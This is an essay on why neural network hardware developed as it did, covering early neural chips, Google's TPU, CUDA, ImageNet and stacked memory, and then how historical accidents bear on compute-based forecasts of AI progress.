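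Holler, one of the developers of Intel's ETANN chip, soon had doubts about the whole approach. In *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*, he compared nine chips, including ETANN, by dividing the connections each could compute per second by the number of weights it held. For a brain the ratio is around 100, if each synapse handles about 100 pulses a second. For ETANN it was about 195,000. The chip could run a tiny network extremely fast, but speech and vision needed a much bigger network at a moderate speed. Holler wanted 10 million weights at a billion connections a second. He called the existing chips "supersonic slugs" and did not expect them to become big business soon. He was more hopeful in 1993, when Thorson, Warthman and Holler predicted in *A Neural-Network Audio Synthesizer* that within a decade more neural networks would run in hardware than in software.

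Adaptive Solutions, a company in Oregon, designed something much closer to a modern GPU. Its CNAPS chip had 64 small digital processors that carried out the same instruction on different data. The factory put 80 on each chip and switched off faulty ones, which reduced waste. CNAPS was programmable, so it could train networks as well as run them. Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991) reported in *CNAPS* that four chips could update 1,067 million weights a second during backpropagation, compared with 7 million on a Cray 2 supercomputer. These were the company's own figures, and CNAPS worked with short integers, which need far less circuitry than the Cray's long floating-point numbers.

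| Chip | Arithmetic | Weights on the chip | Connections per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANNA | Analog, 6-bit weights | 4,096 | 4 billion |
| ETANN | Analog, about 6 bits | 10,240 | 2 billion |
| CNAPS | Digital, 8-bit weights | 262,144 | 1.6 billion |

Mitsubishi used CNAPS in a system that read 400 printed Japanese characters a second, and physicists used it to filter data from particle collisions (Misra and Saha, 2010, *Artificial neural networks in hardware*). CNAPS never found a large market, though its maker was still shipping boards and testing its next chip in September 1996, according to a progress report to the US military (Henry, *High Performance Hardware and Software for Pattern Recognition and Image Processing*).

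### Why ordinary processors won

Dan Hammerstrom, who founded Adaptive Solutions, later concluded that the winning strategy was to use off-the-shelf chips. He gives three reasons in *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures*: manufacturers sold those chips in volume for many purposes, programmers already had software for them, and Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup from a specialised chip.

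Amdahl's law concerns the part of a program that the new chip does not speed up. If a program spends a fraction p of its time on neural network arithmetic, and the chip does that part s times faster, the whole program runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose that p is 0.8 and s is 100. The program then runs only 4.8 times faster, because the other fifth takes as long as before. Engineers at Berkeley met this problem when they planned a chip for speech recognition. University of California, Berkeley's *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997) describes how much of a recogniser's time went on preparing the sound and piecing together words, which had nothing to do with neural networks.

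This also explains how ordinary processors could overtake specialized ones within a few years. If CPUs double in speed every two years, a 100-fold advantage lasts about 13 years and a 4.8-fold one about four and a half. A company that needs two or three years to develop a chip loses more than half of the smaller lead before it sells anything. Misra and Saha mention a test of a small network on two commercial neural network machines, where training was mostly either slower than on a workstation or only moderately faster. LeCun notes that within two years of ANNA, people could run convolutional networks just as fast on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure.

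The lack of a mass market, which Hooker emphasises, made it harder for chips built for neural networks to keep up with CPUs. If a chip costs $30 million to develop, the bottom of her range for today, the company has to recover $3,000 per chip if it sells 10,000, but only $3 if it sells 10 million. Small sales therefore meant high prices and long gaps between versions, during which CPUs kept improving.

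Both conditions had changed by about 2010. CPUs were improving more slowly, so a specialised chip would keep its lead for longer. Some internet companies also had enough work in their data centres to justify a chip solely for their own use.

### Google's TPU

Google had considered special hardware since 2006 but saw no need for it, because the few programs that could use such chips ran almost for free on spare CPUs (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with speech recognition running on neural networks, it would have to double its data centres, which would be very expensive with CPUs. It started an urgent project to build a chip with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. Fifteen months later the chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU),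 was working in Google's data centres. It could run neural networks but not train them, and Google bought GPUs for training.

The main part of the TPU is a systolic array, an idea from the late 1970s whose name compares the regular pulses of data to a heartbeat. It consists of a grid of cells, each of which holds one weight. Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons:

z1 = w11 x1 + w12 x2 and z2 = w21 x1 + w22 x2.

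The top row of cells holds w11 and w21, and the bottom row holds w12 and w22. The calculation takes three steps:

1. x1 enters the top-left cell, which computes w11 x1. The cell sends the product down and passes x1 to the right.
2. x2 enters the bottom-left cell, which adds w12 x2 to the number from above and so completes z1. Meanwhile, the top-right cell computes w21 x1 and sends it down.
3. x2 reaches the bottom-right cell, which adds w22 x2 and completes z2.

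The next example follows one step behind the first, so every cell is soon in use at every step. The TPU's grid has 256 × 256 cells. Each input it reads from memory is used in 256 multiplications as it moves along its row, and unfinished sums move only to the cell below. This saves a lot of energy, because reading a large memory uses much more energy than multiplying. With 65,536 cells, two operations per cell and 700 million steps a second, the chip can perform 92 trillion operations a second. These operations use 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough to run a trained network.

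A GPU uses part of its area to cover memory delays that neural networks mostly don't have. On the SIGARCH blog, Mithuna Thottethodi and T. N. Vijaykumar explain that a graphics program often cannot predict which piece of a texture it will need next, so it has to wait for the data. The GPU switches among thousands of tasks to stay busy during these waits, but storing their unfinished work can take 400 million transistors. A neural network reads its weights in a known order, so a chip can fetch them in advance and needs only a small buffer. Thottethodi and Vijaykumar think this puts GPUs at a fundamental disadvantage for neural networks.

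Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server CPU and an Nvidia K80 from the same period. They used six networks that represented 95% of the neural network work in Google's data centres. The table gives speeds relative to one CPU chip, and the K80 column covers one of the two chips on that card.

| Network | K80 | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain layered network 1 | 2.5 | 41.0 |
| Plain layered network 2 | 0.3 | 18.5 |
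| LSTM 1 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| LSTM 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Convolutional network 1 | 1.6 | 40.3 |
| Convolutional network 2 | 2.7 | 71.0 |
| Average, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The LSTMs gained least because the TPU could not fetch their weights quickly enough. To work at full speed, the chip needed to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times after fetching it, but the LSTMs used each byte only 64 or 96 times.

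The weighted averages make the TPU about 15 times faster than the K80 GPU, with 25 to 29 times as much work per watt, excluding the host server's power. Some of this advantage came from the test conditions. The developers of one network required almost every answer within 7 milliseconds, which held the GPU to 37% of its speed on that network without the limit. The CPU ran floating-point arithmetic, although 8-bit code had made it about 3.5 times faster on the one network for which Google had written such code. If every network had gained as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in work per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, which would still have been plenty to justify the project.

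The K80 column matters most for the counterfactual. For running networks under Google's conditions, a GPU was barely better than a CPU. Google would therefore have had nearly as much reason to build the TPU in a world without GPUs, provided the speech networks had still existed.

### Would demand have been enough?

The short post *Would we have invented GPUs just to run ANNs?* imagines what is essentially world D, where neural networks run on CPUs but not on graphics chips. It argues that people would build special hardware only if neural networks were already useful on CPUs, and that they would have been, because GPUs are only about ten times faster. Users of neural networks would then have created demand for custom chips. The post concludes that these chips would have arrived anyway but would now be "several years behind".

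The tenfold figure is reasonable, since it falls within the range of 4 to 16 estimated above for 2010. The claim about usefulness also has good support. The cheque readers were worth using in the 1990s without GPUs, and by 2009 Microsoft, Google and IBM were using deep networks to make far fewer speech recognition errors. LeCun writes that such systems were in Android phones and other products within 18 months.

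The main objection is that Google ordered the TPU after researchers had used GPUs to show that deep learning worked. A common reply, that speech recognition and very large networks were already running on CPU clusters, is only partly right. Google did train its billion-weight picture network on CPUs, and by 2012 it was training speech networks on CPU clusters too. Its 2013 projection was also about running speech networks on CPUs. But the Toronto researchers whose results helped start the move to deep networks in speech had trained theirs on Nvidia GPUs, and Microsoft's researchers also used GPUs.

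They could probably have managed with CPUs. Take a speech network with 10 million weights and 1,000 hours of recordings, cut into 100 slices a second. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each slice, so one pass through the recordings takes

6 × 10^7 × 3.6 × 10^8 ≈ 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

The Core i7-960 that Intel tested in 2010 would need 2.7 days for one pass at its matrix multiplication speed, and about four weeks for ten. Ten such CPUs could finish all ten passes in under three days if they lost no time exchanging data. A company could easily afford ten CPUs, but the computation would have been a serious obstacle for a student or anyone who wanted to try fifty versions.

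Berkeley's speech researchers had already shown that demand for speech recognition could lead to a chip for training neural networks. With funding from the US Office of Naval Research, they designed the T0 processor and built more than 50 computer systems around it. Jouppi and colleagues cite a 1990s measurement in which T0 trained networks 20 times faster than a workstation. The researchers used T0 for networks with 1 to 10 million weights, as large as the deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues listed in 2009. Their speech recognisers matched the best conventional ones with far fewer parameters, and several companies adopted the method.

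But this success did not lead to bigger and better neural network chips. The new recognisers were about as good as the old ones, so nobody had to double a data centre to run them. Demand on Google's scale required networks clearly better than other methods and a service with a huge number of users. The post makes the step from useful networks to custom chips sound too automatic, because networks were useful in 1997 and Google did not decide to build its own chip until 16 years later.

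The actual timeline suggests a rough estimate of the delay. Speech networks began to outperform other methods in 2009. Google made its projection in 2013, installed TPUs in 2015, and introduced a second TPU, which could also train networks, in 2017. If the speech results had come three to five years later without GPUs, and every other step had taken as long as it did, the first TPU would have appeared between 2018 and 2020, and the first one that could train networks between 2020 and 2022.

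Google might have moved faster, because it would have had no GPUs to buy for training and a reason to design for both training and inference from the start. It might also have moved more slowly, because the project would have been riskier with only speech to justify it. Jouppi and colleagues wanted a chip that could serve many kinds of network, and AlexNet and the results that followed had made neural networks look promising for images and translation as well as speech. "Several years" is therefore a fair guess for the chips themselves, though the guess depends on one company that happened to have an enormous speech service.

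Chips built for neural networks would also have been a poor replacement for the graphics card in a student's computer. Google built the TPU for its own data centres, whereas anybody could buy a GTX 580 in a shop. If the field had gone straight from CPUs to TPUs, a few companies would have had plenty of computing power and everyone else would have had much less.

Jouppi and colleagues calculate that replacing the TPU's ordinary memory with GDDR5, the fast memory that manufacturers had developed for graphics cards, would have roughly tripled the speed the chip achieved. In world A, where games never find a mass market, GDDR5 might not have existed or might have cost much more.

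### Other possible substitutes

Two of the most powerful alternatives came from the games business. The Cell chip, which Sony, IBM and Toshiba designed for the PlayStation 3 of 2006, combined one ordinary core with eight small ones for arithmetic. Its theoretical speed was about 200 billion FLOP/s, roughly twice what Intel measured on its CPU four years later. Each small core could work only on data in its own 256 kilobytes of memory, and programmers had to write explicit instructions to move data in and out. They could have managed this for neural networks, because the data needs of neural network code are predictable. Cell would have been a good substitute in world D, but in world A nobody would have sold it cheaply by the million.

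Intel's Larrabee was also meant for graphics. It had many simple CPU cores, each able to process 16 numbers at once. In 2009 Intel gave up on selling it as a graphics card, but it developed the design into the Xeon Phi, which it sold from 2012 for scientific work. So there was some demand for a chip of this kind outside games. But Intel might not have begun the project without Nvidia's market to aim at.

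CPUs were also moving towards parallel arithmetic, partly to handle sound and video. The Berkeley engineers thought Intel's multimedia instructions of the 1990s applied the same principle as their own chip, since both added fast parallel arithmetic to a general-purpose processor. People would have wanted to play music and films on their computers even without 3D games, so CPUs would probably still have improved in this way in world A.

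Researchers were using FPGAs, which have no connection with graphics, for neural networks before AlexNet. LeCun's laboratory at New York University built one system in 2008 and another, NeuFlow, in 2010. NeuFlow ran convolutional networks at about 150 billion operations a second on 10 watts, while an Intel CPU reached 94 billion in matrix multiplication. The figures are only loosely comparable, because they come from different programs and kinds of arithmetic. Microsoft later put FPGAs in its data centres, where they ran convolutional networks 2.3 times as fast as a 16-core server.

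Google also began the TPU project with FPGAs and dropped them because they could not compete with the GPUs of the time. Without GPUs, the FPGAs would have had to beat only CPUs, and Google might well have kept them for a few years. FPGAs would have been less convenient for research. To get the best speed from Microsoft's system, a user had to write long programs in a language for describing circuits, while TPU users could write short ones in TensorFlow.

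Supercomputing is the least promising source of cheap chips. Scientists had wanted parallel arithmetic for decades, and by 1991 people had run backpropagation on a Cray 2 and on the Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer. But laboratories bought few machines and paid a great deal for them. In 2005, a dollar spent on BlueGene/L bought about 1 million FLOP/s. In 2009, a dollar spent on Intel's $570 CPU bought about 165 million. CPU progress over those years explains perhaps a factor of four, and BlueGene/L's price also covered the rest of the computer and its network, which explains some of the remainder, but a large gap is left. Supercomputer builders also turned to mass-market designs. In 2008 Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, became the first computer to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s, using an improved version of the PlayStation's Cell processor.

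### How much frontier AI uses non-graphics chips now

Google and Amazon now have large numbers of chips that were not developed from graphics processors, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium training chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's share. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

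Nobody appears to publish the share of frontier training done on each type of chip, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides data for working out a rough range. It estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers in December 2025 as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Main types of chip |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Nvidia GPUs |
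| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Nvidia GPUs |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Nvidia GPUs |

The total is about 6.1 million. Chips other than GPUs supplied 19% of it if Google DeepMind used the same mix of chips as Google as a whole and Anthropic used only GPUs, or 45% if neither company used any GPUs. Anthropic uses all three types, so about a third is a reasonable central guess. The share for training could be well above or below a third, because Epoch AI's figures include computing for research and for serving customers, and its estimate for DeepMind alone ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

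## Other accidents in the chain, from one company's software to phones and image collections

Besides a cheap parallel chip, deep learning needed people to write software that let ordinary programmers use the chip, to collect and label a million photographs, and later to pay for better factories and faster memory. Each of these can look like another lucky accident, and we can apply Fogel's test for railroads to all of them by asking who else would have supplied them, and how much later.

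### What CUDA cost Nvidia

CUDA grew out of Brook, a programming language that Ian Buck developed as a doctoral student at Stanford with support from Nvidia and DARPA. Brook translated fairly ordinary code into shaders. Nvidia hired Buck in 2004, and he and John Nickolls turned Brook into CUDA. Buck had also worked with Steinkraus on training a neural network with shaders, so at least one person at Nvidia knew very early that graphics cards could train neural networks.

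Nvidia then put CUDA on every GeForce, its line of gaming cards. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, Huang says that programmers choose a system mainly because many people already own it. His example is Intel's x86 design, which was widely criticized but outlasted more elegant rivals. Nvidia was selling millions of GeForce cards a year, so students and scientists would own a CUDA machine without having decided to buy one. The company also taught classes at universities and wrote books.

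Huang says that CUDA raised costs by 50% at a company with a gross margin of 35%. The cost of a card that sold for $100 would have risen from $65 to $97.50, and gamers would not pay extra for something they didn't use. He recalls that Nvidia's market value fell from perhaps $7 billion to about $1.5 billion. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (2024) repeats the journalist Stephen Witt's account, in which Wall Street reacted "with dismay" and the shares lost 70% by the end of 2008. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009, then fell for three years.

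Nvidia's accounts only partly fit this story. According to Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010), revenue rose by a third in the first full fiscal year after CUDA's release, which ended in January 2008. Profit rose from $449 million to $798 million, and the shares gained 19%. The shares crashed the following year, losing 69% while an index of chip companies lost 40%. By then, Nvidia had announced that a weak packaging material was causing trouble in some of its laptop chips, and customers and shareholders had sued.

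At that winter's lowest price, $5.75, the 542 million shares listed in Nvidia's previous annual report were worth about $3.1 billion, twice the figure Huang remembers. The gross margin was 29.4% in the quarter that ended in January 2009 and 44.7% a year later, according to results reposted by TechPowerUp. Huang's figures imply a margin of 2.5%. CUDA was surely expensive, but investors had several other reasons to sell. The decision was probably less of a gamble than Huang now makes it sound, so Nvidia was less likely to have decided against CUDA.

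### Who else would have written it

World C above has programmable graphics cards but no CUDA. *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023) describes how ATI, Nvidia's main competitor, launched a rival system called Close to Metal in 2006. AMD, which bought ATI, later dropped Close to Metal for OpenCL, an open standard that works on several companies' chips. Huang says OpenCL already existed when CUDA came out, but its first version appeared only in December 2008. Its designers had CUDA to learn from, so OpenCL might have taken longer in world C.

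Understanding AI writes that AlexNet would not have been possible without CUDA. This may be right for a student project in 2012, because CUDA gave programmers control of a small, fast memory on the chip that shaders could not use in the same way, and OpenCL was younger and had fewer ready-made routines. But it is too strong as a claim about deep learning in general, because people trained convolutional networks with shaders in 2006 and at least two other companies wanted to make such work easier. A reasonable guess for the delay in world C is one to three years.

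Nvidia could also have kept CUDA but restricted it to expensive professional cards. Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory would probably have coped. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalls that his group tried gaming cards before buying a four-GPU Nvidia Tesla system for its work on speech. Students without a well-funded laboratory would have lost much more.

Whether CUDA or OpenCL became the standard was much more open to accident. Huang's reasoning about the cards already in people's computers is essentially Arthur's model of lock-in, except that Nvidia deliberately paid for its early lead.

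### Nvidia's late recognition of deep learning

When Nvidia developed CUDA, Huang had in mind work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Hinton heard about graphics cards from a former student in about 2006, and his group found that the cards made its programs run 30 times faster, though Intel's tests suggest that better CPU code would have narrowed that gap considerably. In 2009 Hinton told about a thousand researchers at a machine learning conference to buy Nvidia cards, then wrote to the company to ask for a free one.

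Hinton tells the well-known story of Nvidia's refusal in two ways. In *Machine Learning*, an interview series from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he says the company declined. In the Sana interview he first says Nvidia said no, then corrects himself: "They just didn't reply." An unanswered request for one graphics card is weak evidence about a company's strategy.

Nvidia's statements to investors are better evidence. In the results Nvidia reported in early 2009, Huang listed game physics, 3D glasses, CUDA and mobile computing among the year's advances. A year later he looked forward to a new GPU design, a chip for tablets and more 3D glasses. He didn't mention AI in either statement. The Irish Times' *Nvidia played its way to the domination of AI* (2023) reports that Nvidia put more effort into mobile computing and visual simulation than into machine learning, and that Huang recognised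 AI's potential in 2012, after AlexNet.

This makes CUDA look less contingent. It depended on the belief, shared by ATI and the companies behind OpenCL, that people outside graphics would want cheap parallel computing. If it had depended on one executive foreseeing deep learning in 2006, it would have been very lucky, since hardly anyone did.

### ImageNet and the people who labelled it

When Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, most computer vision researchers used small image collections and doubted that bigger ones would help. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Her earlier collection, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images, which she had checked herself over a few months. For ImageNet she chose about 22,000 countable nouns, such as "ambulance" and "zucchini". She planned to find pictures of each with Google's image search and pay students to check them.

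Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Then she heard about Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website launched a couple of years earlier where people all over the world do small tasks for small payments. Using it cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final collection, making at least 42 million judgements, and the project still nearly ran out of money.

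Crowd labour may not have been indispensable, because AlexNet needed only the competition's images, about 1.4 million, or a tenth of the whole collection. If the 18-year estimate was for something like the final size, students could have labelled that share in about two years. Student labour would have cost more per picture, and Li would have had to plan a smaller collection from the start. Without Mechanical Turk, a useful version of ImageNet might have come at about the same time or a few years later, depending on who was willing to pay.

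Li was harder to replace because few people wanted what she was making. Most researchers ignored ImageNet even after she published it in 2009. Support vector machines won the first two competitions with small improvements, fewer teams entered the second, and Li began to wonder whether the project had failed.

But speech researchers already had millions of examples, Hinton explains in the Stanford interview, because DARPA had paid for large collections of recordings so that it could compare systems. The big companies' speech groups had therefore switched to neural networks before AlexNet. In his account, the later success with photographs persuaded the companies that the method worked for perception in general. Without ImageNet, they would have had the evidence from speech just as early but would have waited longer for the evidence from photographs.

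The Toronto entry came closer to not happening than the dataset did. Hinton admits that he did not really want to work on ImageNet. Ilya Sutskever did, and he prepared the images to make the job easier for Krizhevsky, who wrote the code and ran it on two graphics cards in his bedroom. Yann LeCun had also realised that a convolutional network could win, but he could not interest any of the students or postdocs in his laboratory. About a year after AlexNet, Andrew Zisserman, a former sceptic, had a group making better networks than Toronto's. If Krizhevsky had also said no, somebody else would probably have won with a similar network by about 2014.

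### Phones, stacked memory and mining

Smartphones helped pay for the factories that make today's AI chips. A new generation of chip manufacturing costs many billions of dollars, so a factory owner needs a customer who will buy in huge quantities immediately. For TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, that customer has usually been Apple. Apple put TSMC's 7-nanometre chips into iPhones in September 2018, and Nvidia's first data-centre GPU made with that process, the A100, followed in May 2020. The iPhone was again more than a year ahead in the next generation.

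Phones had little to do with AlexNet. It was trained on Nvidia's GTX 580, which TSMC made with its 40-nanometre process, and graphics companies were among the first big customers for that process. Without smartphones, Intel would still have built advanced factories for PCs and servers, as it had for decades, but TSMC would have moved more slowly. AI chips after about 2018 might then have been one manufacturing generation, or roughly two years, behind. That delay would have affected large language models but not the start of deep learning.

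Stacked memory also came too late for AlexNet. Manufacturers stack several memory chips and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, so a processor can read far more data per second than it could from ordinary memory chips spread around it. AMD and the Korean company SK Hynix developed the version called high-bandwidth memory, and AMD first sold it in June 2015 on a gaming card, the Radeon R9 Fury X. Nvidia's data-centre cards used it from 2016, and Google's second TPU used it from 2017.

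In this case a substitute was already on sale, because the American manufacturer Micron had developed its own stacked memory. Fujitsu used it in supercomputers from about 2015, and Intel put a related version into the 2016 Xeon Phi. If AMD had not wanted faster graphics cards, AI chip designers could have bought Micron's memory or a derivative. It would probably have cost more at first, and the delay might have been a year or two.

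Cryptocurrency mining is the weakest candidate. Miners bought large numbers of graphics cards because the cards could quickly make the guesses that earn new coins, and Rella argues that this demand made GPUs faster and more efficient. But the great rush for Ethereum, which people mined mostly on GPUs, began around 2017, too late to explain the beginning of deep learning. By then, Bitcoin miners had moved to chips built only for mining.

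Mining also uses different calculations from deep learning. Mining Ethereum mainly required fast access to memory, and Tensor Cores were no use for it. GPUs did not improve unusually fast over the period that Epoch AI's price-performance figures cover, which includes the big mining booms. Miners gave Nvidia extra revenue, but they also caused shortages and drove up the prices that students paid. In 2021 Nvidia slowed down mining on some of its gaming cards to keep them available for gamers. Mining's net effect on AI could easily have been negative.

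### How accidents combine

Even if every item on such a list has only a modest chance of going wrong, the chances multiply. Suppose deep learning needed five independent things by a certain date, and each had an 80% chance of arriving in time. The chance that all five arrive is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

On this calculation, deep learning was a two-to-one outsider. Now give each requirement one substitute, independent of the original and equally likely to arrive in time. A requirement then fails only if both suppliers fail, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance that all five are met is

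0.96^5 ≈ 0.82.

In general, with n requirements, k possible suppliers for each, and a chance p that any one supplier delivers in time, the chance of success is (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n. With p at 0.8, this gives:

| Requirements | One supplier each | Two suppliers each | Three suppliers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 82% | 96% |
| 10 | 11% | 66% | 92% |

The number of suppliers matters more than most people would guess, but a list of lucky events leaves it out. For example, listing only "Nvidia released CUDA" omits Close to Metal and OpenCL, which were other ways to program GPUs.

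Long lists also exaggerate contingency because any step can be split into smaller ones. "ImageNet existed" can become "Li moved to Princeton", "a colleague mentioned WordNet", "somebody told her about Mechanical Turk" and so on, each with a probability below one. With enough steps, the product of these probabilities approaches zero for any event, even one that was bound to happen in some form. The calculation then gives the probability of one detailed path to the event, when the question was how likely the event was by any path.

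The people who compile these lists also start from what happened and look for what helped, so they rarely include bad luck. LeCun's students turned down ImageNet, LeCun spent six years away from neural networks, and Nvidia paid little attention to its most useful customers for years. Deep learning might have come sooner if some of these had gone the other way.

A requirement that isn't met on time is usually met later. The delays add up only when one step has to follow another, as when Google ordered the TPU after speech networks had proved useful. Otherwise they overlap. If a replacement for CUDA had come two years late and a replacement for ImageNet three years late, researchers would have waited three years in total, because they would have been waiting for both at once.

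These calculations all assume that the events are independent, but many aren't. Cheaper chips led to digital cameras, large numbers of online photographs and better graphics cards, so some requirements tended to be met together. Success is therefore more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities would imply. Without substitutes, the chance rises from 33% to 80% in the extreme case where all five requirements are either met or missed together.

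Shared causes can also remove the substitutes. According to heise online's *Jensen Huang*, Huang has said that "without GeForce, there would be no CUDA", and without a games market there would probably have been no Close to Metal either. AMD would have had no gaming card on which to sell stacked memory, and the PlayStation's Cell chip would not have existed. If each substitute always fails when the original does, the second supplier adds nothing and the 82% falls back to 33%. The 82% would be far too optimistic in world A, where removing the whole games market takes away many of the substitutes together. Most of them survive a change at one company, as in world C.

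### AI orders and the price of phones

For years AI researchers used hardware that gamers and phone buyers had largely paid for. By 2026 the dependence had partly reversed. Phones, PCs and AI servers all need memory from the same few manufacturers. These manufacturers can use much of their factory capacity for either ordinary memory or the stacked memory in AI chips, and AI companies are willing to pay more.

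The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. Its latest forecast appears in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%, with further falls in 2027. Cheap phones are hit hardest. IDC forecasts about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

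## Whether past accidents should change forecasts of AI progress

What AI companies can do next depends on their current chips, methods and money, so a forecast that starts from these already includes the effects of past luck. Proof that video games had brought deep learning forward by ten years would not change those resources.

Put formally, this is a claim of conditional independence. Let A be a future event, such as AI automating most office work by 2032. Let S be the present state of the field, and let L be the statement that past progress depended on lucky accidents. The claim is that

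P(A | S, L) = P(A | S, not L) = P(A | S).

Suppose A needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so halving the FLOP needed for the same job doubles it. If price-performance grows 1.3-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and A is three years away. This estimate is the same whether GPUs were a fluke or inevitable. Past luck also doesn't have to be followed by a slowdown, because the chips it produced still work.

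The weak point is that nobody can observe future growth rates. Forecasters estimate them from the past, and that lets history back in. How much it can matter follows from

P(A | S) = P(L | S) × P(A | S, L) + P(not L | S) × P(A | S, not L).

If an AI milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by a given date when past progress was lucky and a 50% chance when it wasn't, the forecast depends on how likely it is that progress was lucky. Raising that probability from 50% to 80% lowers the forecast from 40% to 34%. If the two chances are equal, the forecast doesn't change. So anyone who revises a forecast because of past accidents has to explain why the two chances differ.

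### How forecasters turn computation into dates

The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, then projected when somebody could afford it. The smallest anchor starts from the computation a brain does while growing up, which is 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds). The largest, an estimate for the whole of evolution, is about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra's median date for such an AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

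A tenfold change in hardware caused by a historical accident is small compared with the 17 orders of magnitude between Cotra's anchors. Her assumption that hardware price-performance would double every 2.5 years held up well. She was further off on algorithms. She assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two or three years, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that they reduce it about sixfold a year, halving it every four or five months.

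More recent forecasters start from what models can do. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one month of work is about eight doublings away, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

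In the same calculation, a one-off tenfold jump in the horizon removes 3.3 doublings, which brings the forecast date forward by two years. Halving the growth rate delays it by 4.8 years, and by more if the target is further away. An accident that raised the level of AI once therefore matters much less for a long forecast than one that made forecasters misjudge the growth rate.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers. It now prefers to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds programmers up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how quickly uplift minus one doubles and extrapolates until uplift is high enough. The project switched partly because nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would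 have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

### Gains that happen only once

A fitted growth rate is misleading if part of the growth cannot happen again. Suppose hardware improves by a repeatable factor R each year and also gets a single jump J at some point during T years. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the whole period will measure a yearly factor of

R × J^(1/T).

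Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for Nvidia's data-centre cards from 2016 to 2025 make it possible to roughly separate the steady gain in 32-bit speed per dollar from the extra jump due to 16-bit arithmetic and Tensor Cores.

| Source of improvement | Gain over nine years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 12-fold | 1.32 |
| 16-bit arithmetic and Tensor Cores | 10-fold | 1.29 |
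| Both together | 120-fold | 1.70 |

Extrapolating the combined rate for five years gives a 14-fold improvement, compared with fourfold for the repeatable part alone. The actual figure is probably between the two, because precision can be lowered more than once, but only a few times. Going from 32-bit to 1-bit numbers takes five halvings, each of which roughly doubles the speed, and chips already on sale have used three of the five by calculating with 4-bit numbers.

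The effect on dates is smaller than the effect on hardware. In the example above, using 1.7 for hardware instead of 1.3 brings A forward from 3.0 years to 2.7. If spending stopped growing, the same change would bring it forward from about five years to a little over four.

The move from CPUs to GPUs distorts forecasts even less, because most of the trends that forecasters now use begin after it. Epoch AI's price-performance data start in 2006 and cover only GPUs, and METR's time horizons start in 2019. The switch distorts only a series that spans it. For example, a tenfold jump inside a ten-year series would inflate the yearly growth factor by about 26%.

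Some of the growth in spending can also happen only once. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had AI computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of that total, but after that, continued scaling would require an economic transformation. The five leading developers had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s in December 2025, so taking over every AI chip in the world by the following May would have only about tripled their computing power.

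A single model can create the same illusion. When one of Anthropic's models scored unusually well in 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. If so, it would have brought later progress forward and would be unable to keep up the pace. The model's price, about five times higher, fits that explanation.

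Algorithms look at first like the worst case of all, because much of their past gain came from changes that can happen only once. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain up to 2023, with the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributing a factor of 352, or 72% of the doublings. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that developers had always tuned transformers roughly optimally, except for one mistake about how to scale them, which was corrected in 2022.

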